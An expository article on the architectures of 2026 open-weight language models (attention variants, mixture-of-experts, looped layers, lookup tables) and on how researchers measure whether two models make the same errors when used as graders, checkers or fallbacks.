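# Remaining architectural differences among frontier language models and their effect on shared errors

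## How language models are built and how shared errors are measured

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Companies increasingly use several models together. One model grades another's answers, a second takes over where the first has failed, or a group of models answers the same question and the majority decides. Grading is already routine. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists models that score benchmarks, filter training text, supply reward signals during training and monitor deployed systems. All these uses assume that the models fail differently, and according to the paper, almost nobody tests that assumption.

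A buyer who wants models that are less likely to fail together might choose ones with different internals. Nearly all leading models are based on the transformer, but they no longer share every part of that design. A buyer could pair a model that draws on all the earlier text at every step with one that relies mostly on a running summary of it. Testing whether such a pair fails together less often requires some knowledge of how the models work, and a measure of shared errors that does not count two models as similar just because both are accurate.

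### One token through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. An encoder processed the source sentence, and a decoder produced the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the model has to produce the next token after "The keys to the cabinet", which is five tokens if each word counts as one.

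The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned list of numbers (512 in the 2017 base model, sometimes tens of thousands in large models today). It also needs information about each token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. To provide this, Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

The vector for "cabinet" then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from other tokens. At every position the model multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. To update "cabinet", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, "cabinet" included, which yields one relevance score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output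 is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. The division keeps the scores moderate. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so long keys would produce very large scores. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, and training would have hardly any gradient to work with.

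If the scaled score for "keys" is 2 and the other four scores are 0, softmax gives "keys" a weight of e²/(e² + 4), about 65%, and each of the others about 9%. The updated vector for "cabinet" then carries mostly information from "keys". If training has gone well, this includes the fact that "keys" is plural, which the model needs in order to give "are" a higher probability than "is". A mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Each layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 base model had eight heads per layer, each working with 64 numbers.

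The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which treats each position alone:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 transformer, each feed-forward network expands a token's 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. These networks usually contain a large share of a model's parameters.

Each part adds its output to the token's vector rather than overwriting it, so between layers the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which all layers communicate. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The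 model selects a token, say "are", appends it to the text and repeats the process. A model that generates text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it, is called autoregressive.

When "are" joins the text, the model needs a new query, but the keys and values of the five earlier tokens stay the same because the mask kept later tokens from influencing them. The model therefore stores them in a key-value cache. A University of Washington lecture describes generation as a loop in which the model compares each new token's query with every key so far, so it has to reread the whole cache for every token it produces.

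The cache grows by one key and one value per head, per layer, for each token of text. An illustrative model with 60 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each stores 2 × 60 × 64 × 128 numbers per token, or about 983,000. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 2 megabytes per token, so a text of 100,000 tokens would fill nearly 200 gigabytes. The total number of scores rises with the square of the text's length, because the model computes a score between each token and every token before it.

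Much of the variety among current designs comes from attempts to reduce the computation and memory that models need. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* catalogues changes to attention: heads can share keys and values, the model can store them in compressed form, or each token can attend to only some of the earlier ones. Designers can also replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. They can replace each feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and have a small router send each token through only a few. DeepSeek V3 does this and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at each step. Designers can also abandon left-to-right order, so that the model fills in or revises many positions at once. Most of these changes leave the basic structure intact. Raschka's *The Big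 LLM Architecture Comparison* notes how similar in structure GPT-2, from 2019, still is to the models of 2024 and 2025.

### Architecture, weights and data

A model's architecture is the fixed layout of its computations. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the matrices. In the 2017 paper, Vaswani and colleagues trained the same architecture once on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and once on 36 million English–French pairs. The resulting weights translated English into German in the first case and into French in the second.

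They also used a different vocabulary for each language pair. The vocabulary is part of the tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into tokens, which developers normally choose before training begins. Two models with identical layers can have different tokenizers, so one may receive a word as a single token and the other as three. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, a stage called post-training. The standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), has separate chapters on tokens, transformers and post-training.

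Released models tend to differ in all of these ways at once. If a model from Google and a model from DeepSeek share few errors and use different attention, the attention might be responsible, but so might the companies' data, tokenizers or post-training. Conversely, two models with different architectures may make similar errors because one developer trained on the other's outputs. Raschka calls it notoriously hard to trace performance to its ingredients, because datasets and training techniques vary widely and developers often document them poorly. The same difficulty applies to tracing errors. A clean test would train both architectures on the same data with the same tokenizer and recipe, which would require a full training run for each.

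### Counting shared errors

Researchers measure shared errors by giving two models the same questions, with known answers. Joint failure is the share of questions that both models get wrong. Error agreement, the main measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) computes joint failure only over questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, which makes the number larger. Two models fail independently if one model's failure on a question makes the other's neither more nor less likely. In that case, joint failure over all questions is the product of the two error rates.

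Two hypothetical models each answer 1,000 four-option questions with 80% accuracy, so each gets 200 wrong. If they fail independently, the second model errs on a fifth of the first one's 200 errors, which makes 40 joint errors. If wrong answers are also spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models choose the same wrong option in a third of those 40 cases, or about 13. Another hypothetical pair with the same accuracies has 120 joint errors, 72 of them identical.

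| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent pair | Invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Exactly one right | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | about 13 | 72 |

Error agreement is 33% in the independent pair and 60% in the invented pair. Its effect depends on how the models are used. If the second model checks the first and any disagreement raises a flag, the independent pair flags about 187 of the first model's 200 errors. The invented pair flags only 128, and the other 72 pass as confirmed. If the second model instead replaces the first wherever the first fails, only joint failure matters, whether or not the wrong answers match. The replacement corrects 160 errors in the independent pair and 80 in the invented pair. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the joint failure rate to set a ceiling on accuracy.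 A system that returns one of its members' answers cannot be more accurate than one minus the rate at which all members are wrong, whether it picks a model for each question, takes a vote or escalates from a cheap model to a strong one. That ceiling is 96% for the independent pair and 88% for the invented pair.

How often two models give the same answer is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 81% of questions through correct answers alone. The invented pair gives the same answer on 792 questions, or 79%, so raw agreement would rate it as less alike than two unrelated good models, even though it shares 60% of its errors.

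Chance correction deals with this by comparing the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of zero means no more agreement than chance, and a score of one means complete agreement. An older version, error consistency, counts a question as agreement if both models are right or both are wrong. For the invented pair, observed agreement is 0.84 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, so the score is 0.5. Goel and colleagues object that two models that are always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. Their measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement, and can use the probability each model assigns to each option. Using final answers alone, CAPA gives the invented pair a score of (0.792 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.40.

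Their study also shows why the correction is useful. Nine models graded other models' free-text answers without an answer key, and each gave higher marks to models that resembled it on CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

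A low correlation is still no guarantee of few joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues use an identity that holds for any two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ between their errors:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The invented pair has a correlation of 0.5, so the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 120 questions in 1,000. If a less similar but weaker model replaces the second one, with a correlation of 0.3 and an error rate of 30%, the joint failure rate becomes 0.06 + 0.055 = 0.115, or 115 questions. Joint failures barely fall despite the considerable gain in diversity, because the new model makes more errors.

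The "expected" term also depends on how wrong answers are spread over the options. A chance rate of one third is correct only if the three wrong options are equally attractive, and they seldom are. If one wrong option draws 60% of each model's errors and the other two draw 20% each, independent errors coincide 44% of the time. Models may also favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that preserves how each model's wrong answers are spread over the option letters. Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread would imply. They estimate the baseline for each pair from the wrong answers of the other 36 models in their set.

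Under that last choice, a mistake that most models share counts as background, so a pair can score near zero and still have many errors in common. The score is useful for testing whether two particular models are more alike than most, but the plain count is better for estimating how many errors a checker will miss.

Joint failure has a similar weakness, since the product of two error rates is the right expectation only if all questions are equally hard for each model. If half of the 1,000 questions are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 35% error rate, both models are still 80% accurate. If they fail independently within each half, they share about 62 errors instead of 40, with no common design or training to account for the difference. Tieman and Markou's correction for joint failure does not remove this effect of difficulty.

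Mistakes in the answer key can do the same, because two models that both give the true answer are then marked wrong in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 15 models on rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of its questions as possible key errors. Removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Hard questions, tempting options and bad keys affect models of every design, so the invented pair's 120 joint errors show nothing about architecture unless they are compared with those of a second pair that is equally accurate, answers the same questions, and has matching designs.

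## Designs in use at the end of 2026

Comparing the architectures of two models requires published designs. Developers disclose the most about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the size, layer types and memory use of each model it covers. It has 93 entries for 2026, dated from 27 January to 23 November.

Many of these entries are later versions of the same model. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 keep the 744 billion parameters and 78 layers of GLM-5, and other companies have published fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A census of designs should count each such family once. This rule excludes any entry with essentially the same size and number of layers as a model already counted, unless the developers trained the two separately. A 2026 model built on a 2025 base counts once, at its first appearance.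 The count also excludes three more entries because the gallery gives no licence for them, so their weights may not be public. One is Z.ai's new flagship, GLM-5.4, which the company announced on 23 November but had not released the weights for four days later, according to Maier's *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (2026).

Of the remaining 71 models, 52 are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which send each token through only a few experts. The other 19 are dense, so every token uses all the feed-forward parameters. The largest dense model has 33 billion parameters, and all larger models are MoE.

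The models also differ in how they read earlier text:

- **Full attention (15 models):** every layer can draw on all the earlier tokens.
- **Sliding-window attention (27):** some layers see only the most recent tokens, typically between 128 and 2,048 of them, and the rest see everything.
- **Sparse attention (9):** a selection rule or a small learned network picks which earlier tokens each token attends to.
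- **Hybrid (20):** most layers replace attention with a recurrent memory of fixed size. In four small models from Liquid AI, short convolutions, which blend each token with a few neighbours, take the place of the recurrent memory.

A model that fits more than one description counts as hybrid if it has any recurrent or convolutional layers, and otherwise as sparse if any layer selects tokens.

Full attention in every layer has become rare among large models. Only three of the gallery's 29 models with more than 200 billion parameters use it, and the most recent, from Tencent, came out in April. Ten of the others use sliding windows, nine use sparse attention and seven are hybrids. These totals are approximate because the gallery is one person's selection. It omits at least one large open model, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for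 each token.

The table shows ten of the designs, including GLM-5.4, which is not included in the count. The table's figures come from Raschka. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the same sizes and layer mix for that model.

| Model (month of release in 2026) | Total parameters | Active per token | Layer mix | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 69 linear attention, 24 full | 27 KiB |
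| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 compressed, partly sparse | 9.6 KiB |
| Mistral's largest model (October) | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 72 sparse | 81 KiB |
| Meta's 816B model (October) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 46 sliding-window, 16 full | 248 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 (November, weights unreleased) | about 750 billion | not given | 78 sparse, 28 of them run twice | 93 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion | 38 sparse, 2 sliding-window | 3.1 KiB |
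| Nemotron 3 Ultra, from NVIDIA (June) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 48 state-space, 12 full | 12 KiB |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | 428 billion | 23 billion | 57 sparse, 3 full | 120 KiB |
| Qwen's 397B model (February) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 45 linear attention, 15 full | 30 KiB |
| Granite 4.1, from IBM (April) | 30 billion | 30 billion | 64 full | 256 KiB |

The last column gives the memory that each token adds to the key-value cache, at two bytes per number. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Granite 4.1 needs about 26 gigabytes, while DeepSeek V4-Pro needs about one, despite having over 50 times as many parameters. V4-Pro stores so little because it merges several tokens into one cache entry, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains.

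The column's figures are too high for sliding-window models on long texts. The 248 KiB for Meta's model counts 4 KiB per token for each of its 62 layers, but 46 of those layers discard tokens that fall outside the window. Once a text is longer than the window, only the cache for the 16 full-attention layers keeps growing, by about 64 KiB per token. The figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also too high, because the model stores its cache at about four bits per number and needs only 890 bytes per token.

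### What the models have in common

All ten models in the table are still stacks of layers that add their outputs to a residual stream. They normalise the vectors that enter each layer, usually by dividing each vector by the root mean square of its components. This keeps the input to each layer at a steady size however many layers have contributed to the sum.

Most have replaced the 2017 feed-forward network with a gated one, commonly in this form:

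FFN(x) = (SiLU(xW₁) ⊙ xW₂)W₃

SiLU is a smooth version of the older function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The first product therefore acts as a gate, scaling each component of the second. A few models omit the gate, including a 4-billion-parameter hybrid from NVIDIA.

The models also share the same basic training task, predicting the next token, and generate text from left to right. Many have an extra module that predicts several tokens ahead, but it mainly drafts text for the full model to check. The gallery contains no diffusion language models, which fill in or revise many positions at once.

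Pairing Granite 4.1 with Kimi K3 would vary the attention, the number of experts, the size and the tokenizer, but leave much of the transformer and its training task unchanged. Granite's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and Kimi's about 160,000.

### Newer departures

**Looped layers.** Three of the 71 models, and GLM-5.4, run some of their layers more than once for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. GLM-5.4 runs its first 26 layers once, layers 27 to 54 twice and the last 24 once, so a token passes through 106 layers although the model stores only 78. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, runs its middle 12 layers three times. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement from the company that this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens.

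Z.ai built GLM-5.4 by converting the GLM-5 base model and continuing its training. According to Maier, the second pass at first overwrote each token's vector, so its values grew from pass to pass and the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of each pass's update enters the vector. To avoid storing a second full cache, the second pass rereads the entries the first pass selected and keeps only a 128-token window of its own.

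The published evidence for the loop comes from a smaller test. Z.ai compared looped and unlooped versions of a 30-billion-parameter model with equal parameter counts, though the looped version used about 10% more training compute. The looped version scored higher on all five benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 56.3% against 47.6%. These scores don't show whether the looped version's remaining errors are ones the unlooped version also makes.

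**Multi-stream residual connections.** Eight of the 71 models carry several parallel vectors per token from layer to layer, usually four, instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the update that DeepSeek introduced with V4 as

X′ = BX + C F(AX)

where the rows of X are the parallel vectors and F is an attention or feed-forward part. A combines the vectors into a single input for F, C distributes F's output among them, and B mixes them directly. The model computes all three afresh for each token. With a single vector and A, B and C all equal to one, the formula reduces to x + F(x), the ordinary residual update.

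Repeated mixing over dozens of layers could inflate the vectors or shrink them to almost nothing. DeepSeek prevents this by requiring B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* notes that the parallel vectors add little arithmetic, since F still works on one vector of normal width. In an early experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of operations per token rose only from 13.36 to 13.38 billion, although moving the extra vectors through memory also takes time.

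Kimi K3 changes the residual stream differently, giving each layer a weighted average of all earlier outputs instead of their plain sum. The weights come from a softmax, as in attention, and Moonshot calls the design attention residuals. To save memory, Moonshot groups the model's 93 layers into eight blocks, so even the deepest layers average at most nine vectors, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026).

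**N-gram lookup tables.** An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Some models now store learned vectors for short sequences in large tables, so that they can fetch information about a common phrase instead of computing it. If each word is one token, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash looks up "the cabinet", "to the cabinet" and "keys to the cabinet" when it reaches the last word of "The keys to the cabinet". It applies eight hash functions to each phrase, and each function gives the number of one table row to read. The model then adds the retrieved information to the residual stream through a gate.

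It does this at two of its 40 layers. Each of the two has one table for every combination of three phrase lengths and eight hash functions, which makes 48 tables in all, each with about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Together they hold the 196 billion parameters listed in the table above, but the model reads only 48 rows per token. Raschka lists similar tables in a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from Meituan, where they hold about 135 billion parameters, and in an experimental Qwen model, where they hold 51 billion.

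DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the only one of the 71 models that uses a **causal encoder-decoder**. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes its own keys and values, so a prompt has to pass through every layer before the model can answer. In DeepSeek's model, the lower 20 layers form the encoder and the upper 20 form the decoder. The decoder's keys and values for distant text come from the encoder's final output, so most of the prompt can skip the decoder. As a result, the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text.

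The name recalls the 2017 translation model, but here the encoder, like the decoder, hides later tokens from earlier ones. The decoder computes its own keys and values only for the most recent 128 tokens. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that the split does not shrink the cache by itself. DeepSeek shrinks it mainly by sharing cache entries between layers. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* deployment guide, only four layers produce their own compressed entries, and the others reuse them.

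### How designs spread between developers

Several of these features have already moved from one company to another. The clearest case is Kimi Delta Attention, the linear attention in 69 of Kimi K3's layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains its two main refinements, which let the model edit what its fixed-size memory holds and make each part of the memory fade at its own learned rate. Moonshot also uses the method in its smaller Kimi Linear models, whose public checkpoints appear in *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026).

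The Korean company Upstage released a 250-billion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention on 22 July, five days before Kimi K3 came out. Ant Group's Ling series, which had used a different linear attention in February and April, switched to Kimi Delta Attention in August. Z.ai adopted it the same month in a 320-billion-parameter GLM model. Five of the 20 hybrids in the census, from four developers, now use it.

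DeepSeek's sparse attention has spread at least as widely. Z.ai adopted it for *GLM-5* in February, and it has since appeared in models from Tencent and Mistral and in Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash. In November, Moonshot released a further-trained version of Kimi K3 in which DeepSeek's method replaces full attention in all 24 layers that had used it. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention. Z.ai's 320-billion-parameter model has 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 with DeepSeek's method, almost the same ratio.

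Early in the year, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used full attention in all 61 layers, while GLM-5 used sparse attention in all 78. A buyer who paired Kimi with GLM in February because of that difference, and kept upgrading both, could have ended the year with two models that used the same kinds of attention layer.

A single developer can change its design within months. In February, MiniMax used full attention in all 62 layers of its M2.5 model, which Raschka describes as a deliberate choice to avoid the newer alternatives. By June, 57 of the 60 layers in MiniMax M3 used sparse attention, and M3's October successor uses it in all 60. A buyer who relies on a difference in design would have to check it again at every upgrade.

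Copying also produces pairs of models that are useful for testing. A German-English model released in July has exactly the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but its developers trained it on a different mixture of text. If the two make different errors, the layer layout cannot be the reason. The two versions of Kimi K3 are nearly the opposite case, since they share parent weights but use different attention in 24 layers. Moonshot also trained the later version further, so attention is not the only difference between them.

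## The view that remaining differences mainly save memory and computation

Most attention designs in use today are meant to reduce the memory and computation needed to process long texts, so a buyer is unlikely to gain much independence by mixing models that use different ones. Ordinary attention usually puts most of its weight on a small share of the earlier tokens, so a more efficient version can skip or compress the rest and still produce nearly the same output. Leading developers also train on similar text with the same next-token objective, so their models should have similar knowledge and similar gaps, however the layers store their memory. Raschka comes close to this view in a review of the designs of spring 2026, attributing the savings to architecture and the quality mostly to data and training recipes. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* likewise treat nearly every component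 of that model as an efficiency measure. The exception is attention residuals, which add about 4% to the training cost and improve results a little.

A line of algebra shows when a cheaper version comes close to the original. Suppose the tokens it leaves out held a share ε of the attention weight. If o is the full output, o′ the output from the remaining tokens alone, and u the weighted average of the values left out, then

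o = (1 − ε)o′ + εu, and therefore o − o′ = ε(u − o′)

With ε at 1%, the approximate output is off by 1% of the difference between the two averages. In "The keys to the cabinet", "keys" held 65% of the weight and the other four tokens about 9% each. A version that reads only "keys" and "cabinet" covers 74% of the weight, and the share of "keys" rises to 88%, so the model would probably still write "are". A version that skips "keys" loses the information that the subject is plural. Each design has its own rule for what to skip or compress, so if differences in attention cause different errors, those errors should appear where the rules treat important information differently.

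### Storing less for each token

Grouped-query attention (GQA) keeps all the query heads but makes several of them share one set of keys and values. With H query heads and G sets, head i computes

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d_k) V_g, where g = iG/H, rounded up

With 64 query heads and eight sets of keys and values, heads 1 to 8 use the first set, heads 9 to 16 use the second, and so on. Each head still forms its own query, so heads that share keys can weight the tokens differently.

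The cache then holds 2 × layers × G × d_k numbers per token. A model with 64 layers and eight key-value heads of width 128 stores 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 256 KiB, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes 26 gigabytes, as it does with Granite 4.1. If 64 query heads each had their own keys and values, the same text would take 210 gigabytes.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, gives every head its own keys and values but stores them in compressed form. A learned matrix projects the vector h_s of token s down to a short latent vector c_s, which goes into the cache. Further matrices project it back up to a key and a value for each head i:

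c_s = W_D h_s

k_s,i = W_K,i c_s and v_s,i = W_V,i c_s

Since q · (W_K c) equals (W_Kᵀ q) · c, the model can multiply the new query by the transposed up-projection W_Kᵀ once and take the dot product of the result with each cached latent vector. It therefore doesn't have to rebuild the keys for earlier tokens.

Position information gets in the way of this shortcut. Many current models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on where the token stands, so that their dot product reflects the distance between them. This method is known as rotary position embedding. A rotation between q and W_K would change the combined matrix for every distance, and the model could no longer prepare the query once. DeepSeek's solution is to leave the latent part unrotated and cache a second, short key r_s that carries the position and serves all heads. The score that head i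 gives token s from position t is

(q_t,i · k_s,i + p_t,i · r_s) / √(d_k + d_r)

where p_t,i is the rotated part of the query and d_r is the length of r_s. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) writes out the form that the hardware computes, in which the two parts of the query meet the cached latent vector and the positional key directly. Kimi K3 doesn't face the problem, because it has no positional embeddings at all.

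DeepSeek V3 caches 512 latent numbers and 64 positional ones per token in each of its 61 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes 61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or about 69 KiB, and 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The same calculation with 24 layers gives the 27 KiB listed for Kimi K3, whose 69 linear-attention layers do not enlarge the cache as the text grows.

GQA and MLA are both conservative changes, but they can affect a model's quality to different degrees. Raschka cites DeepSeek's own experiments with V2, in which GQA did worse than ordinary multi-head attention, while MLA preserved quality much better and could even outperform ordinary attention. Model size may matter too. Colleagues told Raschka that MLA works well only in larger models, and the Indian company Sarvam uses GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model but MLA in its 105-billion-parameter one.

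### Reading fewer tokens

Sliding-window attention changes only the mask. With a window of w tokens, position t may attend to position s only if

t − w < s ≤ t

Information can still travel further than the window, because tokens inside the window already carry some information from earlier tokens. After n sliding-window layers with a window of w tokens, it can have travelled up to n(w − 1) positions, though in diluted form. Models therefore include some full-attention layers, which can retrieve distant details directly. Google's Gemma 2 alternated sliding-window and full-attention layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 used five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer and cut the window to 1,024 tokens, and Google's tests found only a slight loss of quality.

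With a similar ratio, the 64-layer GQA model would have 11 full-attention layers and 53 sliding-window layers. For 100,000 tokens, the full-attention layers would need 4.5 gigabytes and the sliding-window layers 0.2 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's sparse attention selects tokens by content instead of distance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra network, the lightning indexer, which gives every earlier token s a relevance score for the current token t:

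I_t,s = Σⱼ w_t,j ReLU(q_t,j · k_s)

Here j runs over the indexer's few heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer's queries, keys and weights are separate from those of the main attention. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about 2% of a 100,000-token text. Unselected tokens stay in the cache, and the model may select them at the next step.

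For a text of L tokens, the main attention's work grows with 2,048 × L instead of L². The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, so each score takes little computation. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* reports a cost of about $0.30 per million tokens at a context of 128,000 tokens, down from $2.30 for the version without sparse attention.

| Design | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Cache read for each new token |
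|---|---|---|
| GQA, 64 full layers | 26.2 GB | 26.2 GB |
| GQA, 11 full and 53 sliding-window layers | 4.7 GB | 4.7 GB |
| MLA, 61 full layers | 7.0 GB | 7.0 GB |
| MLA with sparse attention, 61 layers | 7.0 GB, plus the indexer's keys | 0.14 GB, plus the indexer's keys |

How well the approximation works depends on the indexer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested indexing schemes on DeepSeek-V3.2 that use progressively less computation, labelled from 1/2 to 1/32. At 1/8, scores on three long-text benchmarks fell by less than one point, within the margin of error. At 1/32, they fell by 2.7 points on LongBench, 8.6 on RULER and 29.8 on LongBench v2. A distilled version of the 1/32 scheme reduced the LongBench v2 loss to 5.2 points. Sparse attention can replace full attention across a wide range of these schemes and then fail badly, and average scores on short questions would not reveal the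 failure.

DeepSeek V4 goes further by merging tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one cache entry and attends to all the entries, about 780 for a text of 100,000 tokens. Compressed sparse attention merges fewer tokens at a time and uses an indexer to select which entries to attend to. Both also keep a window of recent, uncompressed tokens. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers that select 512 entries each and 20 that use heavy compression.

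With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 does. But its attention is hard to describe as the same operation made more efficient. MLA keeps one entry per token, so a head can put all its weight on one number in a long document. V4 merges that number with its neighbours, so the head can only weight the whole group. Raschka notes that DeepSeek published no test that isolates the new attention, and that V4's good results also reflect better data, a new optimiser and other changes.

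### Replacing attention in finished models

The best evidence that these designs are interchangeable comes from finished models in which developers replaced the attention and continued training, using a small fraction of the original compute. In an early case, Ainslie and colleagues (2023), who introduced GQA, converted Google's encoder-decoder model T5-XXL by averaging the key and value matrices within each group of heads and training for another 5% of the original compute. The average score over summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per example fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28.

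DeepSeek adopted sparse attention in the same way. It started from the base model of V3.1-Terminus, which had full MLA, and first trained only the indexer, with all other weights frozen. It trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how full attention, summed across heads, distributed its weight over the earlier tokens. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens, so that it could adapt to attending to only 2,048 earlier tokens at a time.

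To make the comparison fair, DeepSeek deliberately matched the training configuration of the new model, V3.2-Exp, to that of its predecessor:

| Benchmark | V3.1-Terminus, full attention | V3.2-Exp, sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
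| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Codeforces (programming rating) | 2046 | 2121 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| SWE Verified (software repair) | 68.4 | 67.8 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Each of the two mathematics contests has 30 problems, and both changes are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth. The drop on Humanity's Last Exam is less likely to be noise, since the exam has over 2,000 text questions. Outside tests found no decline on long texts, where sparse attention could hurt performance most. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than its predecessor on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents.

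But models with equal scores can make very different errors. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, and at 85.0% each model gets about 1,800 of them wrong. The two sets of errors could be identical, or they could have no question in common. If the models failed independently on questions of equal difficulty, they would share about 270. DeepSeek published only totals, so we can't tell from its table which of these cases is true. To find out, someone would have to compare the models' answers question by question. They would also have to run the old model twice to see how much its errors change between runs, because these models choose their words partly at random and even two runs of one model don't fail on exactly the same questions.

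The step from Kimi K3 to its November successor, K3.1 Pro, which replaced full MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention, is a weaker case. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. On the overall index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it rose from about 44 to about 55, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), a Chinese news article. But Moonshot attributes the gains on its Kimi blog to substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. The comparison can show only that sparse attention didn't do enough damage to cancel the gains from post-training.

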